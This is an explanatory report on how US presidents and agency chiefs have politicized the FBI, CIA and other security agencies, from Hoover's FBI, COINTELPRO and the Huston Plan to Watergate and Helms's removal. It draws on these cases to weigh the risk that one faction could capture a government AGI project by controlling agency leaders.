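# Politicization and loyalty purges in US security agencies, and the risk to a government AGI project

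## The agencies, who can fire their leaders, and what counts as a loyalty purge

The US security agencies are the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the intelligence agencies and the armed forces. They hold surveillance powers, secret files and weapons that no other part of the government has. Politicizing such an agency means using or reshaping it to serve the interests of a leader or party rather than its lawful task. Both presidents and agency chiefs have attempted this. If a security agency built artificial general intelligence (AGI), could one person or faction take control of the AGI by controlling the agency's leaders?

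Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. In an agency-run AGI project, a security agency would direct the development and use of such a system, whether its own staff or a contractor built it. Several writers have proposed government AGI projects since 2024. The worry is capture, in which one person or faction controls the project and can use it for their own ends despite the rules. A chief who wants to misuse an ordinary agency needs many people to cooperate, from the agents who open the files to the lawyers who give approval, and some of them refuse, leak or resign. AGI could do much of their work, so more would depend on the few people at the top.

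### Who runs the agencies

The president chooses the head of every major security agency and the Senate votes on the choice, but the details vary. *U.S. Intelligence Community (IC)* (2026), a table by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, covers the intelligence agencies. The Service's *FBI Director Nominations, 1973-2017* (2018) covers the FBI, and the U.S. Code's *§ 152. Chairman* covers the country's senior military officer.

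| Post | What the organization does | Who fills the post | Term and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI Director | Investigates federal crimes; counters spies and terrorists inside the country | President nominates, Senate confirms | One ten-year term; president may dismiss at any time |
| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Oversees the intelligence agencies and advises the president | President nominates, Senate confirms | No fixed term; president may dismiss at any time |
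| Director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Gathers intelligence through human sources and analyzes it | DNI recommends, president nominates, Senate confirms | No fixed term; president may dismiss at any time |
| Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own; the director also leads US Cyber Command | Defense Secretary recommends with the DNI's agreement, president nominates, Senate confirms | Military assignment; president may end it |
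| Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Studies foreign armed forces for commanders and the Pentagon | Defense Secretary recommends after consulting the DNI, president nominates, Senate confirms | Military assignment; president may end it |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Heads the council of top officers that advises the president; commands no troops | President nominates a serving officer, Senate confirms | Four-year term "at the pleasure of the President" |

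The right-hand column describes at-will removal, the power to dismiss an official without giving a reason. The alternative is for-cause protection, which allows removal only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. Congress has given that protection to the heads of some regulatory commissions, but not to anyone in the table. The Supreme Court revisited the law on removing officials in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

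The DNI's post has the widest reach of these. Congress created it in 2004, after the commission on the September 11 attacks recommended an overseer who did not also run the CIA. The director sets priorities for 18 organizations and manages their main budget, for which the administration requested $81.9 billion in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2025). The director is subject to the president's "authority, direction, and control" under the U.S. Code's *§ 3023. Director of National Intelligence*, but the intelligence itself should be "independent of political considerations" under the next section. Neither passage provides a mechanism for a director who finds that the two requirements conflict.

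Congress wrote some qualifications into these laws, but they constrain the president less than they appear to. A chairman of the Joint Chiefs must already have served as vice chairman, as head of a service or as a combatant commander, but the president may waive this requirement in the national interest. Anyone "nominated" as DNI must have extensive national security expertise. An acting official, who fills a Senate-confirmed post temporarily without being confirmed, has not been nominated, so the requirement as worded does not apply. This issue arose in June 2026, when Bill Pulte became acting DNI even though lawmakers in both parties doubted his qualifications (Reed 2026, *Pulte takes over as acting DNI as bipartisan lawmakers question his qualifications*).

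### Why elected control is legitimate

Someone has to be able to fire generals and intelligence chiefs, because they control military force and secrets and nobody elected them. The president who directs them at least has to face voters, Congress and the courts, so the weaknesses in the table aren't by themselves a reason to give presidents less power over these posts. Two wartime removals illustrate this, though one is a much cleaner example than the other.

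General Douglas MacArthur commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War and wanted to press China harder than President Harry Truman did. In December 1950 Truman ordered officials to clear any public statement on foreign or military policy with the State Department or the Pentagon, and the Joint Chiefs passed the order on to MacArthur. On March 20, 1951 they told him that Truman was about to announce the UN's readiness to discuss a settlement. Four days later the *New York Times* printed a statement by MacArthur about China's military weaknesses, and the Joint Chiefs reminded him of the December order. On April 5 Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House, published a letter from MacArthur that spoke of meeting force with "maximum counter force". Truman relieved him on April 11. The Truman Library's *Statement by the President* (1951) contains the public explanation that MacArthur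 could not give "wholehearted support" to government policy. It also lists the orders and statements that the White House released the same day as evidence.

In private, Truman gave the same kind of reason more angrily. In diary pages transcribed by the Truman Library (1951), he wrote of "rank insubordination" and complained that MacArthur had sent an earlier statement to publications hostile to Truman, so his grievance was partly personal and partisan. Truman had made up his mind before he consulted his advisers, but he didn't tell them his view. All four (the secretaries of defense and state, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the diplomat Averell Harriman) advised him to remove MacArthur. The successor, Lieutenant General Matthew Ridgway, was already commanding the Eighth Army in Korea. MacArthur came home to parades, and public opinion ran strongly against the president, according to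 *Truman relieves MacArthur of duties in Korea*, an article from the History channel.

The 2010 case is harder. *Rolling Stone* quoted members of General Stanley McChrystal's staff disparaging the vice president, the national security adviser and President Barack Obama. McChrystal, the top commander in Afghanistan, offered his resignation and Obama accepted it, as FPRI's *The McChrystal Affair and U.S. Civil-Military Relations* (2010) recounts. In *Remarks on the Resignation of General Stanley A. McChrystal* (2010), Obama said that the two men fully agreed on strategy and that McChrystal had carried out orders faithfully, but that the conduct described in the article eroded trust and undermined civilian control. RSIS's *The General and the President* (2010), a commentary written that week, compared the case with Truman's and noted that the principle of civilian authority was the same but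 the grounds differed.

MacArthur had defied a written order, whereas McChrystal lost his command over disrespect, much of it from his staff. That difference matters because a president who removes officers for disrespect is closer to demanding personal loyalty. The surrounding circumstances are mostly what keep McChrystal's removal from being a loyalty purge. Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, both publicly backed the decision, as the U.S. Army's *Judgment, civilian control of military key to Obama's decision to accept resignation* (2010) reported. Obama left the policy unchanged and sent the Senate the name of a replacement, General David Petraeus, who had helped design the strategy from his post at Central Command.

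### Telling ordinary control from a loyalty purge

A loyalty purge is the removal of several officials because a leader doubts their personal or partisan loyalty, and not because of performance, misconduct or open policy disagreement. Leaders rarely announce one. An outsider has to work from the circumstances, and five questions cover most of what an outsider can find out:

1. What reason did the leader state, and can anyone check it?
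2. What reason do documents, witnesses and reporters give, and does it match?
3. What process came first: an investigation, a warning, advice from people free to disagree?
4. Would the replacement look qualified to someone who did not know the person's politics?
5. Did the removed official's subordinates also become targets?

Presidents dismissed two FBI directors between 1973 and 2017 under the same law, and the second case shows that a removal can be made for suspect reasons and still lead to a qualified successor. President Bill Clinton removed William Sessions in 1993, citing a Justice Department report on his conduct. *Why Did Congress Set a Ten-Year Term for the FBI Director?* (Kent, Hennessey and Kahn, 2017) says the investigation began under the previous, Republican administration and found that Sessions had abused FBI resources for personal gain. His successor, Louis Freeh, had been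 an FBI agent, a federal prosecutor and a judge. Some in Congress still objected, and Senator Orrin Hatch called the stated reasons vague. When President Donald Trump removed James Comey in 2017, the stated reasons differed from the reported ones. Kent and colleagues, who are severe critics of that decision, called the Justice Department's rationale pretextual. They pointed to Trump's admission that the FBI's Russia investigation had been on his mind, and to reports that he had asked Comey for a pledge of loyalty. Yet Comey's replacement, Christopher Wray, was a former head of the Justice Department's criminal division, and the Senate confirmed him by 92 votes to 5.

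The answers therefore deserve different weights. Officials can easily supply a reason for a removal, and the reported reason often depends on leaks from people with grievances. What happens to subordinates is stronger evidence. If a president and an agency chief disagree about policy, replacing the chief settles the matter, because the analysts and agents below can carry out the new policy as they did the old. So a policy disagreement doesn't explain removing subordinates whose only connection to the dispute is that they worked for the wrong person or on the wrong case. New chiefs routinely bring in their own political appointees, so the most informative cases are removals of military officers and career officials, the employees hired on merit who normally stay when administrations change.

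The test also has a blind spot. It looks for removals, and a leader can get much the same result without firing anyone.

### The means of control

Dismissal is the quickest and most visible means, and for an agency head it normally leads to a Senate vote on a successor. An acting appointment postpones that vote. Lieutenant General William Hartman became acting head of the NSA in April 2025 and was still acting head in late February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's list. Acting officials can also make changes of their own. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director* that Pulte, as acting DNI, cut the DNI's staff before the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton to the post in July 2026.

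Other methods affect lower-ranking officials and attract less notice. Reassignment moves an official to a job without influence, often at the same pay, which leaves little to appeal. Losing a security clearance, the permission to see classified information, ends a national security career without a dismissal, and contractors and former officials can lose theirs too. Blocking promotions suits the armed forces, where senior officers who do not advance generally have to retire. To block one, the defense secretary or the president need only leave the officer's name off the list that goes to the Senate.

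Reorganization eliminates positions rather than firing particular people. In August 2025 the DNI's office announced that it would close three of its centers, including the one that tracked foreign influence operations, and cut its staff by more than 40 percent within weeks. The stated aim was to streamline the office, and the law does require the director to eliminate waste, so the cuts alone are ambiguous evidence of a purge, whereas firing 40 percent of the staff by name would be clear evidence. Prosecution is the gravest of the seven means. It can't succeed without a court, and usually a grand jury, but an investigation can frighten and bankrupt its target long before a judge looks at the evidence.

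Agency chiefs hold several of these tools in their own right. *50 USC 3036* allows the CIA director to dismiss any CIA employee whenever the director thinks it advisable in the national interest, whatever other laws provide. A president who wants to reshape the CIA therefore needs only a cooperative director, and a director could also do it without anyone else's cooperation.

### Two directions of capture

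Either an agency's own chief or the president can capture it. Chiefs do so by staying long enough to fill the agency with people who depend on them and by holding secrets that make their superiors afraid to act. The standard example is J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for 48 years until his death in 1972. Presidents do so by installing a loyal chief and removing anyone who objects. Job security for directors makes it harder for a corrupt president to fire an honest one, but it also makes a corrupt director harder to remove.

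Congress faced both dangers at once in the 1970s, with Hoover recently dead and President Richard Nixon's White House under investigation for Watergate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Ten-Year Term for FBI Director* (1974) lists two purposes for the committee's bill: to insulate the director from "undue pressure" and to stop a director from becoming "too independent and unresponsive". Ten years is longer than two presidential terms, and a director who cannot serve again has no reason to court the president for reappointment. Senators considered a four-year term with an option for a second, and rejected two ten-year terms as too long. Robert Byrd, who chaired the subcommittee on the FBI, also raised the idea of an independent agency whose director could be fired only for cause. Members of both houses conceded that the Supreme Court's precedents would probably not allow it.

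The 1976 law capped the director's tenure but did not limit the president's removal power. The committee instead offered what it called a cautionary message. It wrote that long and serious disagreement over law enforcement policy would justify a mid-term removal, but a new president's wish for his "own man" would not, and that the Senate could enforce the distinction when it voted on the successor. The cap on tenure has held fairly well, apart from a two-year extension that Congress granted Robert Mueller in 2011. The Senate's check on removals is weaker. After each of the two removals up to 2017, the Senate confirmed the president's nominee within six weeks of receiving the name. It may have influenced whom the president chose, but it did not penalize either president for creating the vacancy. It also has leverage only while the president wants a confirmed director rather than an acting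 one.

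## 1924 to 1972: J. Edgar Hoover's FBI

J. Edgar Hoover took over the FBI in 1924 and led it under eight presidents. Any of them could have dismissed him, but none did, even after he reached the mandatory retirement age of 70 in 1965 and his appointment came up for renewal every year.

Much of the evidence on why comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 and obtained the FBI's internal memoranda. Its *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) cites a 1924 warning by Harlan Fiske Stone, the attorney general who appointed Hoover. Stone wrote that a secret police carries the possibility of abuses that are "not always quickly apprehended or understood".

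### How Hoover kept the job

Hoover could hire, promote, transfer and dismiss FBI employees much as he liked, because most civil service rules did not apply to them. Heads of field offices sent him political gossip in personal letters, and Mark Felt, a former senior official, testified that they could do so to win his favor. The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* includes one such letter, from 1964, about a rumor that a senator's allies had offered a likely challenger $50,000 to stay out of the race.

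Crossing Hoover could end a career. William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's domestic intelligence work since 1961 and had recently become its third-ranking official, told an audience in October 1970 that the Communist Party had nothing to do with the country's race riots and student unrest. Hoover asked how he was supposed to get his appropriations if Sullivan kept "downgrading" the party. A year later, Hoover had Sullivan locked out of his office. This account comes from Sullivan himself, in what he told the committee's staff. He had also been working against Hoover's policies behind his back, so the speech was probably not the only reason Hoover locked him out.

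Politicians had a different reason for caution, which was the FBI's files. Bureau headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and the FBI routinely searched its records for information on every newly elected governor and member of Congress. The official who ran its press and congressional office said the results helped in "selling" hostile members of Congress on the FBI. Hoover did not need to threaten anyone, because members widely believed that he had a file on each of them. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, told the House in April 1971 that fear of surveillance could compromise people in public life as effectively as surveillance itself.

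The FBI also managed its public image. It reviewed scripts for television shows about the bureau and kept a list of hostile people whom its staff were not to contact. The list eventually reached 332 names, including the mystery writer Rex Stout, whose novel *The Doorbell Rang* had annoyed the bureau. Nicholas Katzenbach, attorney general in the mid-1960s, told the Church Committee that Hoover had it "both ways": the attorney general, formally his superior, took responsibility for the FBI's work and so shielded him from public criticism, while Hoover's popularity shielded him from the attorney general. From Franklin Roosevelt's time, Hoover often bypassed the Justice Department and dealt directly with the president.

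### Favors for presidents of both parties

That direct channel carried a good deal of political intelligence. The committee found examples under every president from Roosevelt to Nixon, and some were on the FBI's own initiative.

| President | What the FBI did | Who started it |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin Roosevelt (Democrat) | Filed the names of people who sent the White House critical telegrams, 1940 | The White House |
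| Harry Truman (Democrat) | Reported on a former Roosevelt aide's attempts to influence appointments, 1947 | Hoover |
| Dwight Eisenhower (Republican) | Reported the lobbying plans of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, 1956 | Hoover, in reports that began with possible racial violence |
| John Kennedy (Democrat) | Wiretapped lobbyists and officials during a fight over sugar import quotas, 1961–62 | Attorney General Robert Kennedy |
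| Lyndon Johnson (Democrat) | Searched its files on the Senate staff of his election opponent, Barry Goldwater, 1964 | A White House aide |
| Richard Nixon (Republican) | Gave Vice President Spiro Agnew damaging material on the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy, 1970 | Agnew, according to Hoover's memo; Agnew denied asking |

Some of these began with a defensible purpose. The sugar wiretaps were part of an investigation of foreign lobbying, but they also picked up how members of Congress planned to vote. According to a later FBI memo, the taps had "contributed heavily" to the administration's success in passing its bill.

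The squad that the FBI sent to the 1964 Democratic convention in Atlantic City followed the same course. Cartha DeLoach, the FBI's liaison to the White House, testified that Johnson's staff wanted warning of violence, but the squad's reports focused on the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party, a civil rights group that was challenging the state's regular delegation for its seats. DeLoach passed on which governors the group hoped would call the White House, which compromise it would privately accept and what Martin Luther King Jr. expected Johnson to do. An agent remembered DeLoach saying, after a long call with a Johnson aide about the president's "image", that the call might have sounded political but did the bureau no harm.

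Hoover could distinguish security work from political work when he wanted to. In 1968 an aide to Vice President Hubert Humphrey asked for a similar squad at the Democratic convention in Chicago. Hoover refused and told his Chicago office to report only extreme action or violence.

Under Nixon the FBI wiretapped fourteen government officials and three reporters between 1969 and 1971, officially to find out who was leaking secrets. For three of the seventeen, the committee found no record that anyone had claimed a national security reason. Two of those three were White House domestic policy advisers with no access to foreign policy papers. At least two taps continued after their targets had left the government to advise Senator Edmund Muskie, then the leading Democratic presidential prospect. From May 1970 Hoover sent his wiretap summaries to H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's political adviser and chief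 of staff, instead of Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. In an earlier report, Hoover had warned that Clark Clifford, a former defense secretary, was planning an article against Nixon's Vietnam policy, and White House aides discussed how to counteract it.

The committee held both the presidents and the FBI responsible, and thought the favors strengthened the FBI's position whichever party was in power. Presidents got information they could not decently have asked anyone else for, and accepting it made it harder for them to discipline Hoover. Hoover's senior staff did not see it as their job to object. Thomas Bishop, a former assistant director, told the committee it was not his place to demand a president's legal basis for wanting to see a file.

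### Truman's loyalty program

Officials also used FBI files to help decide who could work for the government. In March 1947, Truman's Executive Order 9835 required a loyalty check on every civilian employee and applicant in the executive branch. Republicans had just won Congress after accusing the Democrats of tolerating communists, and Truman wanted to deal with the issue before Congress did.

A case began with a search for the person's name in the records of the FBI and other agencies. If the search turned up something damaging, FBI agents interviewed colleagues, neighbors and acquaintances and sent their findings to a loyalty board in the person's department. The board could drop the case or bring written charges, which the employee could answer at a hearing with a lawyer and witnesses. An employee who lost could appeal to the head of the department and then to a central Loyalty Review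 Board, whose rulings were advisory. The FBI could withhold the names of its informants, so employees often could not question their accusers, and sometimes the board did not know who the accusers were either. At first a board needed reasonable grounds to believe that someone was disloyal to rule against them, but from 1951 a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty was enough.

Published totals conflict mainly because they count different things. Most of the people described as "investigated" (estimates range from three to five million) had only the name search, while the FBI fully investigated more than 20,000. Counts of dismissals under Truman range from just over 300 to about 560, and the higher counts include applicants the boards rejected. Several thousand more people resigned or withdrew before a ruling. The often-repeated estimate of 2,700 dismissals covers 1947 to 1956, so it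 includes Eisenhower's replacement program, which from 1953 also removed people as security risks over matters such as drinking or homosexuality.

The order's test was loyalty to the government of the United States. An official who despised Truman and voted Republican could pass, so the program was not a personal or partisan loyalty purge. But membership in a suspect organization, or even "sympathetic association" with one, counted as evidence of disloyalty, and the attorney general, a political appointee, drew up the list of organizations. A president who wanted to test personal loyalty could have used most of the same procedure with a different list.

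### COINTELPRO

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI not only watched people but also tried to disrupt their lives and organizations, in operations it called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) describes five programs, against the Communist Party (from 1956), the Socialist Workers Party (1961), white supremacist groups (1964), Black nationalist groups (1967) and the student-based New Left (1968). The bureau applied these labels loosely. It put King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the Black nationalist "hate groups", and the supervisor of the New Left program could define the New Left only as "more or less an attitude".

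FBI officials traced the first program to Supreme Court rulings that had made it nearly impossible to prosecute Communist Party members. They turned instead to methods they had used against foreign spies. Agents mailed people anonymous letters accusing their spouses of adultery, contacted employers to get targets fired, and spread false rumors that members of violent groups were police informers. Much of the rest was petty, such as mailing reprints of *Reader's Digest* articles to college administrators.

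Field offices proposed actions to headquarters, where a supervisor reviewed each one and passed it to more senior officials. Nobody below the assistant director for domestic intelligence could approve an action, and many proposals went to Hoover himself. The committee counted 3,247 proposals and 2,370 approved actions. Field offices reported results from only 527 of the approved actions, or 22 percent, even though headquarters had told them to report success when in doubt. Agents who reported good results often received a commendation or a cash award.

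These reviews did little to protect the targets, because the reviewers mainly asked whether an action would work and whether it might embarrass the bureau. FBI inspectors checked that offices were taking part with enough enthusiasm, and the official in charge of them testified that nobody had instructed him to look out for constitutional rights. An approval chain of this kind gives the person at the top better control of the agency but can't restrain that person.

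Officials outside the FBI knew a little about its programs to disrupt domestic groups. Hoover wrote to Eisenhower's attorney general and a White House aide in 1958 about efforts to disrupt the Communist Party, and prepared a briefing for the Cabinet that year. In 1965 he told Katzenbach that the FBI was disrupting the Ku Klux Klan. Katzenbach wrote back with praise, though he later testified that he had never imagined the methods involved. The FBI could produce no evidence that it had told anyone outside the bureau about the programs against the Socialist Workers Party, Black groups or the New Left. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the bureau was doing, and another testified that he could not have stopped it anyway.

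The total of 2,370 leaves out much of the campaign against King, which the FBI filed under ordinary investigation. Robert Kennedy authorized wiretaps on King in October 1963, and agents later hid microphones in his hotel rooms. In November 1964 the FBI mailed King a tape made from these recordings, with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. Officials also offered stories about his private life to reporters, clergy and members of the government. In a headquarters memo of March 1968, a month before King's murder, the FBI listed the possibility that he might abandon nonviolence as one reason for targeting him.

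Exposure ended COINTELPRO. On March 8, 1971, burglars took documents from a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and newspapers printed some of them. The FBI closed the programs seven weeks after the burglary. The Justice Department did not review the programs until 1974. Its lawyers worked from summaries written by the FBI, and they recommended against a criminal investigation, partly because Hoover had personally approved each program.

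### The Huston Plan

In 1970 Hoover stopped President Nixon's plan for illegal surveillance. Nixon was convinced that foreign governments were behind the Vietnam War protests and was unhappy that the agencies could not find proof. Tom Charles Huston, a young White House lawyer who had served in Army intelligence, took up the problem in June 1969 and soon allied with Sullivan. Both blamed Hoover, who had cut back on wiretaps and in 1966 ordered an end to the FBI's burglaries.

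The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) gives an almost day-by-day account of the Huston Plan. On June 5, 1970, Nixon told the heads of the FBI, CIA, NSA and DIA to review how they collected intelligence on radicals and to recommend improvements. He made Hoover chairman, and Sullivan ran the drafting. Hoover opened the first planning session by describing the job as writing a history of unrest. Huston corrected him in front of the other directors, and Hoover afterwards called him a "hippie intellectual".

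The staff produced a 43-page paper with options for the president. Sullivan showed it to Hoover only after the other directors had approved it, hoping that he would go along. Hoover refused to sign. He settled for footnotes stating the FBI's opposition to most of the proposals, which infuriated the heads of the NSA and DIA. At the signing on June 25 he went through the paper page by page, addressing Huston as "Mr. Hoffman", "Mr. Hutchinson" and several other wrong names. All four directors signed. (About a fifth of the text was still secret half a century later, according to the National Security Archive (2020), which publishes declassified documents.)

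Huston then picked out the strongest options and sent them to Haldeman in early July. They would have allowed the agencies to:

- monitor Americans' international communications;
- wiretap and bug more domestic dissenters;
- open mail;
- break into homes and offices;
- recruit more informers on college campuses.

Huston wrote that opening mail was illegal and that break-ins amounted to burglary, but he thought the results were worth the risk. Haldeman replied on July 14 that Nixon had approved. Huston had wanted Nixon to tell Hoover in person, but Nixon said he was too busy, so on July 23 Huston sent the order to the four agencies over his own signature. General Donald Bennett, who ran the DIA, joked with an assistant that Nixon and Haldeman didn't have the nerve to sign it themselves.

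Hoover went straight to Attorney General John Mitchell, who had never heard of the plan and was angry that the White House had bypassed him. Hoover then wrote that the FBI would carry out the instructions at Mitchell's direction, but would seek Mitchell's specific authorization for sensitive methods in individual cases. Mitchell took his objections to Nixon on July 27, and Nixon withdrew the plan the same day. Huston protested to Haldeman that Hoover was going to look "more powerful than the President", but Haldeman did nothing.

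Hoover's motives were mostly not admirable. In one footnote he called opening mail "clearly illegal", but he also warned that word would leak to the press. The FBI had opened at least 130,000 letters between 1940 and 1966, and since 1958 it had been supplying names to a CIA program that also opened mail. According to Sullivan, Hoover said he had no objection to burglary or mail opening as long as someone above him took responsibility, because the work was becoming "more and more dangerous and we are apt to get caught". Sullivan had reason to resent Hoover by the time he testified, but Hoover made the same demand in his own letter to Mitchell. Hoover also had the FBI's authority to protect, since the plan would have set up a permanent committee in which other agencies could outvote the FBI on domestic intelligence.

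Hoover's desire to protect himself was enough to stop the plan, because he insisted that a named superior approve each illegal act, and Mitchell would not. Huston thought Hoover won largely because Mitchell supported him. Sullivan pointed to Nixon's long friendship with Hoover and added that Hoover "had his files". Nixon later told the committee that Mitchell had persuaded him the risk of exposure outweighed the benefit. The other three directors were far easier to remove than Hoover and raised no legal objection. Huston could not recall anyone in the drafting group objecting that a proposal was illegal.

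Hoover had stopped a president from ordering these practices, but his victory was also limited because neither man controlled what the other agencies were already doing. The CIA had been opening mail all along, although the paper it signed for Nixon described the practice as discontinued, and it kept opening mail after he withdrew his approval of the plan. The NSA's list of Americans whose international messages it selected for other agencies kept growing until 1973. Within months, the FBI itself lowered the minimum age of its campus informers from 21 to 18, as the plan had intended.

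## 1969 to 1978: Nixon's use of the agencies and the reforms that followed

Hoover died on May 2, 1972, and the next day President Nixon made L. Patrick Gray, a Justice Department official and longtime supporter, acting director of the FBI. On June 17, police arrested five men inside the Democratic National Committee's offices at the Watergate complex in Washington. The burglars were working for Nixon's reelection campaign, as were the two men who had planned the break-in, former CIA officer E. Howard Hunt and former FBI agent G. Gordon Liddy. Gray's agents began to trace the burglars' cash, and the White House looked for a way to stop them.

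### Favors from the CIA in 1971

The White House had reason to think the CIA would help, because it had helped Hunt the year before. In July 1971 John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy adviser, asked the CIA's deputy director, General Robert Cushman, to help Hunt with some work for the president. Ehrlichman went to Cushman instead of the director, Richard Helms, because he considered Cushman "Nixon's man" at the agency. The CIA gave Hunt a disguise, false papers and a hidden camera without asking what they were for. Cushman stopped helping Hunt in August, after Hunt also asked for a secretary and a New York answering service. Some of the CIA's equipment later played a part in a break-in at the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist, according to the Rockefeller Commission's *Involvement of the CIA in Improper Activities for the White House*, part of a 1975 presidential inquiry. Ellsberg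 had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

That summer the White House also wanted a psychological profile of Ellsberg. The CIA's psychologists objected that he was an American citizen, but wrote it once Helms told them to. *The White House, Helms, and Watergate*, a 2022 article by Peter Usowski in the CIA's own journal, is sympathetic to Helms but includes his admission that he should have refused. Each request had looked small. Helms knew from Cushman about the help for Hunt but did not consult him about the profile, and the staff who wrote it did not know that another part of the agency had equipped Hunt.

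### The June 23 tape

On the morning of June 23, 1972, the chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, told Nixon that the FBI was "not under control". According to the transcript in the Miller Center's *The Smoking Gun* (2023), Haldeman said that Gray wanted to rein in the investigation but didn't know how and had no basis for it. John Mitchell, who had blocked the Huston Plan as attorney general and now ran the reelection campaign, had suggested that the CIA give Gray a basis by telling him to stay out. The agents on the case already suspected a CIA operation, so they would probably find this believable.

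Nixon agreed. The Nixon Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting* shows that later in the meeting he told Haldeman to warn the CIA's leaders that the case would reopen "the whole Bay of Pigs thing", meaning the agency's failed 1961 invasion of Cuba. The real problem was that the FBI was tracing the money. It had traced a $25,000 check to a Republican fund-raiser in Minnesota, and Haldeman expected that by the end of the day it would know the names of Texans whose donations had passed through a Mexican bank.

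Gray, the head of the FBI, was already willing to cooperate with Nixon, but Nixon still needed a false national security reason because Gray could not halt the inquiry without giving his agents an explanation.

### What Helms and Walters did

That day Haldeman and Ehrlichman summoned Helms and his new deputy, Lieutenant General Vernon Walters, an old acquaintance of Nixon's who had been in the job for six weeks. Helms said the CIA had nothing to do with the burglary. Haldeman told Walters to see Gray anyway and ask him not to press the inquiry in Mexico. Helms did not object, since he thought the White House might know something about Mexico that he didn't. He told Walters to do no more than remind Gray of a standing agreement on what to do when the FBI ran into a CIA operation. Walters went further and told Gray that afternoon it would be best to "taper the matter off".

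Gray postponed one interview, with Manuel Ogarrio, a Mexican lawyer who was key to tracing the money, and let the rest of the investigation continue. By June 24 a search of CIA records had found that the FBI was unlikely to endanger any operation in Mexico. Gray did not learn this until he telephoned Helms several days later, and then he wanted it in writing. On July 6 Walters brought him a memo and said he could not ask the FBI to stop on national security grounds. Gray ordered the interview at once and, according to Time's *Watergate I*, warned Nixon that day about the attempt to interfere. The false story had delayed the Mexican part of the case by almost two weeks.

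Helms was slower to refuse Nixon than his reputation suggests. On June 28 he wrote to Walters that the FBI should "desist from expanding this investigation into other areas" that might touch CIA operations. The same day he asked Gray not to interview two CIA employees. The CIA later defended the note, in *Memorandum for Deputy Director Walters from Director Richard Helms*, as consistent with a record of cooperating with the FBI. Helms said he was worried about FBI leaks, which were real. Still, he asked for much the same thing in the note as Haldeman had.

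The CIA clearly refused when the White House asked it for money. John Dean, the president's lawyer, met Walters several times from June 26 and asked whether the CIA could pay the burglars' bail, and their salaries if they went to prison. Walters (1972) wrote in *Memorandum for Record* that he told Dean the scandal would become "ten times greater" if this leaked. In a later statement released by the CIA, he added that he would have resigned before agreeing to pay. Helms supported him and pointed out that only the director could release such funds and would have to report the payment to the congressional appropriations committees. Congress barely supervised the CIA at the time, but even this weak reporting rule gave Helms a reason to refuse.

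The two men later disagreed about which of them had stood up to the White House. Their refusal kept the CIA out of the payments, but Nixon's aides raised more than $400,000 privately to make them, and the payments became important evidence of the cover-up.

### Gray burns the files

On June 28 Dean and Ehrlichman gave Gray some papers from Hunt's White House safe. This allowed Dean to claim that the FBI had received everything in the safe. Gray later testified that Dean called the papers "political dynamite", according to notes published by TalkBank, an archive of recorded conversations. Dean testified that Ehrlichman had first suggested throwing Hunt's briefcase into the river, according to Time's *Dean's Case Against the President*. Ehrlichman denied ever asking anyone to destroy documents.

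Gray took the papers home to Connecticut and burned them that December. They included a cable that Hunt had forged to blame President Kennedy for the 1963 murder of South Vietnam's president. Gray had to hold off impatient agents to delay the Ogarrio interview, but he needed nobody's cooperation to burn the papers, which his investigators did not know he had.

Gray also sent FBI reports on the case to Dean, through the attorney general, from July 21. This came out because he needed Senate confirmation to keep his job. An attorney general had appointed Hoover without a confirmation vote, but a 1968 law required one for his successors. Gray volunteered on the first day of his hearings, in February 1973, that he had been passing material to Dean, according to Watergate.info. Nixon withdrew the nomination in April. Gray resigned later that month, when newspapers reported that he had destroyed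 the files.

Haldeman also misjudged Mark Felt, Gray's deputy, predicting on the June 23 tape that Felt's ambition would make him cooperate. Felt instead became the *Washington Post*'s secret source, as he confirmed in 2005. Nixon had passed him over for Hoover's job, so resentment may have motivated him as much as principle.

### Helms's removal and Schlesinger's cuts

Nixon won reelection in November 1972 and began replacing officials. On November 20 he told Helms that he wanted a new CIA director and offered him an ambassadorship. Haldeman recorded in his diary that Helms was surprised and very disappointed (Nixon Library, *November 20, 1972*). Helms suggested two career officers as successors. Nixon instead chose James Schlesinger, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who took over on February 2, 1973. Helms went to Iran as ambassador.

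Usowski found no evidence in Nixon's papers or tapes that he fired Helms for refusing to pay the burglars, and Helms himself was unsure whether that was the reason. Nixon had also distrusted the CIA since 1960, when he believed it had helped Kennedy's campaign.

A better-documented motive appears in a memo Nixon sent Haldeman on May 18, 1972, a month before the burglary. He complained that the CIA's staff came mainly from the Ivy League and the "Georgetown set", and ordered a 50 percent cut in its executive positions by the end of the year. Officials were to justify the cut only on budget grounds, "but you will both know the real reason". The State Department printed the memo in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume II* (2006). Nixon also wanted recruiters to favor universities whose presidents or professors had supported his Vietnam policy. He wasn't sure how many CIA employees a president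 could remove, but the director already had the legal power to dismiss any of them.

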